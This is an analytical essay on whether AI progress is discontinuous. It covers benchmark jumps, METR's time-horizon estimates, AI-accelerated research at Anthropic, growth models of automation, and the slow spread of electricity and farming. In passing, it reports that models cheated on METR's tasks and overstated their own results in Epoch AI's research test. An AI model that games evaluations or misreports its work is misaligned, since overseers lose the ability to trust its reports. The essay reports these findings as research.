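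Grace's (2020) summary of the results lists the ten events, which include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT of the same weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a discontinuity of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in an image recognition contest, though that record covered only a few years.

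Some jumps happen because a technology has to cross a threshold before it can count towards a record. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic until one had a range of about 1,600 miles, in 1919. The transatlantic speed record then rose about fourfold at once, because it now included sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes.

The choice of measure matters too. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was a huge advance for a short message, but a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships Grace used for comparison had been growing more like a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola reached infinity in the late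 1860s, but nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* until about forty years after its launch.

Other jumps began a period of faster progress. According to AI Impacts, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A change of pace like this can matter more than the jump itself, but a method for finding single large jumps can easily miss a change of pace that starts without one.

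### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

Scores on several AI tests have risen extremely fast. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. People could solve all the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

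Neither test had existed long enough to establish a trend, so AI Impacts' method can't convert these gains into years of progress. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores in November came from the same model, so the difference of almost 30 points between them came from the setup.

A percentage score can also jump suddenly while the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any error causes it to fail, and errors occur at random. If the model makes one error every T steps on average, it completes about e^(−100/T) of such tasks. T doubles with each row of the table.

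| Average steps between errors | Share of 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 20 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 8% |
| 80 | 29% |
| 160 | 54% |
| 320 | 73% |
| 640 | 86% |
| 1,280 | 92% |

The score stays near zero for a long time, rises from 0.7% to 73% over four doublings of T, and then flattens. Someone who watched only the score would infer a breakthrough followed by a slowdown, even though T doubled at the same pace throughout.

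If the real tests worked like this, the rise on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup would require at least a 13-fold increase in the time between errors, and the rise on FrontierMath about a 120-fold increase. Both amount to a doubling roughly every two months. These estimates are rough because the tests' problems don't consist of equal steps, but they suggest that ability improved quickly and that the rises didn't require a sudden jump.

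The time between errors can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right and gains one percentage point a year. The average number of steps between errors goes from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, and becomes infinite in the fifth year, when the model makes no errors. Accuracy has risen in a straight line, but the time between errors has reached a mathematical singularity. A claim that AI is approaching a singularity therefore means little until somebody says which quantity is going to infinity and why that quantity matters.

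### Proofs nobody had found

Mathematical research is better evidence than test scores, because nobody knew the answers in advance. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Li and colleagues report that on 6 October the company released 722 more manuscripts from an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

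In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first computer-checkable version of the proof had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*.

A system that gets 90% of the way to a proof has not proved the theorem, so steady improvement could produce no proofs of famous theorems for years and then several within a few months. The results are still a break in what AI can do, even if the ability behind them grew smoothly. The transition claim is about changes in the world, and these can come abruptly when a steadily growing ability crosses a threshold.

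Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because computers can check the answers cheaply, so the proofs are weaker evidence about medicine or government.

### How long a task can AI complete?

People most often cite METR's time horizon as evidence of acceleration. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates for successive models. The last column of the table shows the horizon's doubling time, calculated between consecutive rows.

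| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The pace seems to have doubled, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the last doubling time could be from 1.3 to 8 months. Lee concludes that the acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

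The jump is also small by AI Impacts' standard. METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months. At that rate, going from 3 hours to 12 would have taken 14 months instead of six, so Claude Opus 4.6 was eight months early. Even a horizon of 66 hours would have been only about two years early.

Longer horizons are harder to measure because METR is running out of tasks that are difficult enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. By November METR staff were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities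 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Two reanalyses help show which parts of the trend can be trusted. The first, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

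The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI systems, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the acceleration look larger, because most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in the 2-to-30-minute range, whereas later models have advanced faster despite the rising difficulty.

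In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He is right about the success rate. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to about 5 hours at 80% success and only 14 minutes at 99%. But under the same assumption, all these horizons grow at the same rate. With a doubling time of four months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours in about two years. The low bar is therefore a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of dependable work, but it doesn't show that progress is slower than it looks.

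### AI systems as researchers

Whether a break could sustain itself depends mainly on how much AI contributes to AI research. It has made small contributions for years. Ord mentions better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a member of its research staff worked. Running time is a poor measure of research output, though, because an agent might spend three days on something a person would finish in an hour or would never have bothered to do. Li and colleagues point out that the company also had more computing power by August, and that people still steered the work.

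AI systems perform much worse when they have to do research alone. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000, which would pay for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. The best two achieved 1% and 1.5%, and the gains of two older models were noise. The comparison is rough because the human cost is an estimate, and newer models may do better.

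Epoch AI found something similar in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results.

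### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent about 11 weeks examining data and interviewing staff. METR's November 2026 report estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

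The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. The result depends on including models that Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, one could still argue that the index jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Marcus cites a graph of a similar index on which even Mythos is close to the trend.

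METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that they could explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

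The finding also has weaknesses that METR acknowledged, two of which the journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, not to messier work. Or Anthropic's records might understate its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

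A doubled pace is compatible with the poor results of AI systems working alone. If AI did half of the research work instantly and people did the rest as before, progress would be twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 90% of the work, including much of what it failed at in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues. Staff told METR that the gains so far came mainly from AI helping people, with some signs that work by AI alone would soon matter more. METR saw nothing that would clearly block further acceleration over the next year, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it got more data.

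By AI Impacts' measure, a year at double speed puts Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend, and getting ten years ahead would take ten years at that pace. The data show a probable change of pace, not a jump. It is too early to know whether the pace will keep rising or has risen once and will stay there, as happens when a company adopts a very good tool.

### How soon could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues calculated how much evidence an ideal observer would need to tell steady growth from runaway growth, in which each improvement makes the next one arrive a little sooner on average. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the original pace.

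If each improvement raises capability by 10%, and the rate of improvement is proportional to capability to the power 0.39, the exponent in their worked example of the feedback loop, then each improvement multiplies the rate by 1.1^0.39, or about 1.038. The natural logarithm of this factor, which we call ℓ, is about 0.037.

A rise of 3.8% is far too small to notice in a single random wait, but the differences accumulate. After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate is kℓ above its starting value. The evidence from each wait grows roughly with the square of this difference, so the total after n improvements is about ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + n²), or roughly ℓ²n³/3. To limit the chance of error to 5% in either direction, the total has to reach 4z², where z is 1.645, the point that a normally distributed variable exceeds 5% of the time. Solving for n gives

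n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3) ≈ 3.19 × 9.0 ≈ 29

The exact answer is 30 improvements, and in the worked example the thirtieth comes after 11.4 months on average. By then capability has risen about 17-fold, and an average of 5.6 months remain before the model's singularity.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the test is reliable | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
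| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An ideal observer gets a useful warning if progress comes in many small steps, but has little time to act on the warning if progress comes in a few large ones.

Real observers need more evidence than this. An observer who doesn't know the original pace would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, or nearly 50 in the 10% case. People outside the companies see only a new model every few months and a noisy score for it, not the individual improvements. The test also assumes that any acceleration began with the first observation, whereas METR found a change partway through the record. It compares steady growth only with runaway growth, so a single step up to a faster pace fits neither.

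### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All of the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the same kind of evidence as METR's findings and shouldn't count as separate confirmation of them.

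Other forecasts for 2027 rely on extrapolation. Thezvi reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation possible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does, and the tests of AI working alone suggest that it is harder. But some forecasts have also been too cautious. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

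The pace of progress in 2027 will be a better test than the record so far. If AI gave a one-off boost, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice the old rate. If the loop sustains itself, the pace should keep rising, to three or four times the old rate and beyond, unless the company deliberately slows down.

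## How fast would better AI change the whole economy?

Even if AI research kept accelerating, living conditions would change only as fast as the rest of the economy could use the results. Software could become a thousand times better in a year while concrete still took as long to set as it does now. The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies the standard model of AI research, argues for this reason that economic growth would speed up gradually.

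Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and could well push American growth above its usual 2% a year. But he expects the gains to be delayed by weak links, which are essential tasks that machines haven't taken over and that therefore limit total output. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, yet they aren't 100 million times as productive.

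### What unlimited software would be worth

The size of the effect depends on how well one thing can replace another, as with computing power and labour in AI research. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), with ρ as in the earlier formula for research effort. Every task is essential when σ is below 1, but not when it is 1 or more.

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is ½. Output, Y, then follows the equation 1/Y = a/S + b/R, where S is software, R is everything else, and a and b are constants. If we measure output so that Y is 1 today, each term on the right equals that item's share of spending. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so a/S is 0.02 and b/R is 0.98. If software became unlimited, a/S would fall to zero and Y would rise to 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%.

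Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of output, and σ is below 1, then

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this to software and to all cognitive work, which is anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of American output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that share pays for cognitive work.

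| Elasticity, σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of output) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The blog Conversable Economist reports that in the published version of Jones's essay, output rises by only 19% even when AI replaces half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

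The formula behind these gains holds everything else constant, including the number of people doing the remaining work. But if AI took over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to other tasks. If they were as productive there as the people and machines already doing those tasks, the resources devoted to those tasks would grow by half. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 78% instead of 19%. Many former office workers would do jobs such as electrical work poorly, at least at first, so the real gain would probably fall between those figures.

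The argument depends heavily on σ being well below 1, and computers provide some evidence that it is. When σ is below 1, something that gets much cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, even if people use far more of it. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. They also cite studies of how easily machines of all kinds replace workers, most of which estimate an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies should overstate σ, because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. But all this evidence comes from machines that couldn't do most human work.

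Weak links may also mean that some of AI's worst effects arrive before most of its benefits. Jones points out that damaging one link in a chain can cause great harm, so someone could use AI that excels at software to attack the financial system long before AI had done much for growth. The transition claim, by contrast, is that life would improve quickly after the change.

### Seventy years of automation

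Jones and Tonetti built a model of the American economy to estimate how long weak links would hold back growth. In the model, production requires many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines, and σ is 0.3. Firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper. At the moment of the switch both methods cost the same, so productivity doesn't change. It rises afterwards because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. A graduate today is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate in 1950 was.

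In the model, productivity growth has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity, such as how well the economy allocates resources. Productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, not counting growth from adding workers or machines. Capital's share of income averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 points a year, so better machines account for all of the growth and the baseline is slightly negative.

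Better machines would have achieved little if firms had used them only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, for the same reason that unlimited software is worth only 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the economy would then have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, but this estimate isn't settled. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. In the March draft, the minimum loss falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk.

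The data on automation are also weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the finding largely disappears.

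They also assume that, among the tasks people still do, firms tend to automate those with the highest labour costs first. Their reason is a paradox that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988, that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while those people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard for them. For the simulations of the future, they rank all tasks from the most to the least suitable for machines and use the past pace of automation to set how quickly suitability declines. Tasks are then automated in that order, each harder to automate than the last.

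### Explosive growth, but when?

The simulations include a feedback loop. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti ran one version in which machines outpace people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as in private business as a whole, and another in which the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

In the slow version, growth in income per head rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. In the long run, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. The two paths look the same for about 75 years, which helps explain why Balsinde's summary describes explosive growth as arriving after "a 75-year delay".

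The fast version has no such delay. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. In slides from May 2026, Jones used newer estimates that put growth at 13% in 2040. An economy growing at that rate doubles in less than six years, which is easily fast enough for a transition that takes a few decades.

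The dates in the fast version are too early, though. It starts in 2020 with income per head growing by 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate, and the economy hasn't kept up that pace since. The simulation is a better guide to duration. It suggests that an explosion might take about forty years once machines everywhere begin to improve as quickly as computers have.

The slow version is closer to an explosion than its modest growth suggests. Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback into one number, Φ (phi), which is 0.95 in the slow version. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and population grows at rate n, income per head eventually grows at Φn/(1 − Φ). With population growth of 1% a year, that is 9% a year when Φ is 0.90 and 19% when it is 0.95. When Φ reaches 1, there is no steady rate. A small error in Φ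 would therefore greatly change the long-run forecast.

### Could AI remove the weak links together?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. The model has one stock of ideas, which improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas inventors in a real economy would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. Farboodi and colleagues find a similar effect in their model of automation and data. When tasks are complements, capital flows disproportionately towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. But incentives don't guarantee success. Inventors could have made fortunes by automating nursing or plumbing at any time in the past fifty years, yet they haven't managed to.

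Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment. AI might change the research process, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Estimates based on the past would then be too low. Coey concedes that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to build a model that includes them.

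The blogger Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that robots will remove the human weak links at about the same time. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for several more decades, such as comforting a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ matters much less once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour, and growth is limited instead by factors such as energy supply.

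The disagreement is mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's time horizons, which measure software tasks, and assumes that physical tasks will follow. That is a large assumption, because a robot can't practise rewiring buildings a million times overnight. But if capable robots did arrive by 2030, manufacturing them might not take long. Suppose factories made a million that year and doubled production annually. By the end of 2037 they would have made about 255 million robots, well above the American workforce of roughly 170 million. They would have to make 128 million in 2037 alone, which is more than the number of cars the world now makes each year.

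New kinds of production might avoid some weak links. Companies could automate a mine, a power station and a robot factory without automating kindergartens. If a group of industries could make everything it needed without people, it could grow as fast as it could copy itself. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that automating production completely, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research alone might not have that effect. This route still requires automating an entire supply chain, and one missing component would become the new weak link.

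In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a growth model with much faster results. It connects several kinds of research, so that better software helps people design better chips, and higher output funds more work on both. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a mathematical singularity within six years. In an article about this research, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

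These results assume that σ is 1, which rules out weak links, so the 13% threshold and the six-year singularity are not evidence that weak links won't slow growth. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important and say their figures are about what is possible. They find that explosive growth can happen despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks quickly enough, so their main dispute with Jones and Tonetti is over the speed of automation. One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic's research institute, but he did this research at the University of Virginia.

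Published forecasts still differ widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with people who think growth above 30% a year is plausible. Epoch AI's model of AI and growth produced surges more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected.

### Forty years of electric motors

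Weak links limit how much an economy gains from a technology that everyone already uses. Change is also slow because people take a long time to start using a technology well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the work of turning those advances into useful products, and the slower process of organisations adopting those products and reorganising around them. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet.

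Electricity shows why reorganisation takes so long. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts connected to the machines by belts. Factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually in a new single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

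Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory, so much of the change waited until old buildings and machines wore out. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) dates the end of the transition to the 1940s and quotes David's description of it as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) draws the same lesson from electricity and computers, which took decades, not two or three years, to affect the whole economy.

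More recent technologies have been slow too. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the American government's robot car race of 2005. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

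AI could spread faster than electricity did, since most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs. An update can reach hundreds of millions of users in a day. AI agents might also do some of the reorganising, and new companies can organise around AI from the start instead of having to restructure. The history of electricity is therefore better evidence about hospitals, factories and governments than about software companies.

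### What the economic data show so far

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Workers are more likely than businesses to use AI. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, though only 16% used it every day.

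Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. This fits the view that companies adopt a tool long before they learn to use it well. But profit is an imperfect measure of benefit. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

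American unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend, so it may have created more jobs than companies say AI has eliminated.

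The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a larger effect in November 2026. America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, mainly because firms held back on hiring rather than laying people off. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. AI is a possible cause, but so are higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

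Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that lasting effects of current language models would probably take years to appear in data on employment, output or productivity. A rough calculation shows how long it might take to detect a change from output figures alone. American income per head grows by about 2% a year on average, but recessions and recoveries typically move the annual figure by about two percentage points. If growth rises permanently by d percentage points, an economist who wants at most a 5% chance of error in either direction needs about (3.29 × 2/d)² years of data.

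| New growth rate | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 173 |
| 3% | 43 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 13% | less than 1 |

A very large acceleration would therefore show up quickly in output data, but no one would live long enough to use those data to tell the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model from no acceleration. Ordinary growth today is also weak evidence against a later acceleration, because even in the fast version growth takes decades to explode.

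The rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks would give an earlier warning. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ as (0.5 + 1.43x)/3, where x is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Φ passes 1, the threshold for runaway growth, when x is about 1.75. They estimate that x is 1.7 for private business, based on ChatGPT's answers about the past.

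## Did earlier technological transitions improve life quickly?

According to the transition claim, life will improve soon after the change, which economic growth alone doesn't guarantee. The most commonly cited precedents are the adoption of farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Both eventually made the economy grow much faster, but most people's lives probably didn't get much better within a generation.

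### Shorter farmers with worse teeth

Most of the evidence about early farmers' health comes from their skeletons. Children who are often ill or hungry grow less, so the length of an adult's long bones is a rough guide to childhood health. Illness and poor nutrition can also leave grooves in tooth enamel and porous patches on the skull. Tooth decay is a sign of a starchy or sugary diet, because the bacteria that cause it feed on those foods.

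*Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (Cohen and Armelagos, 1984), a collection of studies from around the world, reported that health had declined in 19 of the 21 societies that took up farming. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011) reviewed later research and found that in most studies people got shorter as they relied more on crops. Armelagos also worked on this review, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier book. The likely causes are hunger between harvests, dependence on a few crops that lacked essential nutrients, and diseases that spread among settled people and their animals.

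Tooth decay also became more common with farming. *A Healthier Smile in the Past?* (Nicklisch, Oelze and colleagues, 2022) examined 63 adults from three farming communities that lived in central Germany about 7,000 years ago, and found decay in 68% of the adults and 10% of all their teeth. In a worldwide survey published in 1979, the anthropologist Christy Turner found decay in an average of 1.7% of teeth among hunter-gatherers and 8.6% among farmers. Starch seems to matter more than farming itself, since hunter-gatherers in Morocco who ate a lot of starchy acorns some 15,000 years ago had decay in about half their teeth.

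Height is partly inherited, so shorter skeletons don't necessarily mean worse health. The farmers who spread into Europe from the Near East were genetically different from the people already there, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* finds that the height predicted from DNA dropped sharply when they arrived. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the actual heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier hunter-gatherers, the first farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than predicted. With a fuller adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which chance alone could produce about 12% of the time. Only 23 of the skeletons dated from before farming, and the DNA predictions explained just 8% of the variation in height,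 so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

Farming was probably not the only reason people got shorter. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) analyses measurements of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites. In some regions people began to get shorter before they farmed, and average height was lowest between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. Perhaps hunters who were running short of food turned to crops, so that poor nutrition was a cause of farming as well as a result. Height stayed roughly stable in China, where people domesticated millet and rice and long combined farming with foraging.

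Where height did fall, it recovered slowly. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or more than 200 generations, based on 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe. Stock and colleagues link the gains in central and northern Europe to milk, because people there grew taller as a gene for digesting milk in adulthood spread. So far, this timing is the only evidence for the link, and the gene has no detectable effect on the height of British people today.

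The number of farmers grew even while their average body size fell. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, attributes the population growth to women having children closer together. That fits the Malthusian part of Kremer's model, in which extra food supports more people at the same standard of living. Someone who cares about the total number of lives might count this as an improvement, but it isn't the kind described in the transition claim.

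### How healthier people can leave sicker skeletons

In 1992 James Wood and colleagues argued that nobody can infer a population's health directly from its skeletons. They called this the osteological paradox, and McFadden, Anderson and colleagues write in *From Optimism to Opportunity* (2026) that the field is still struggling with it.

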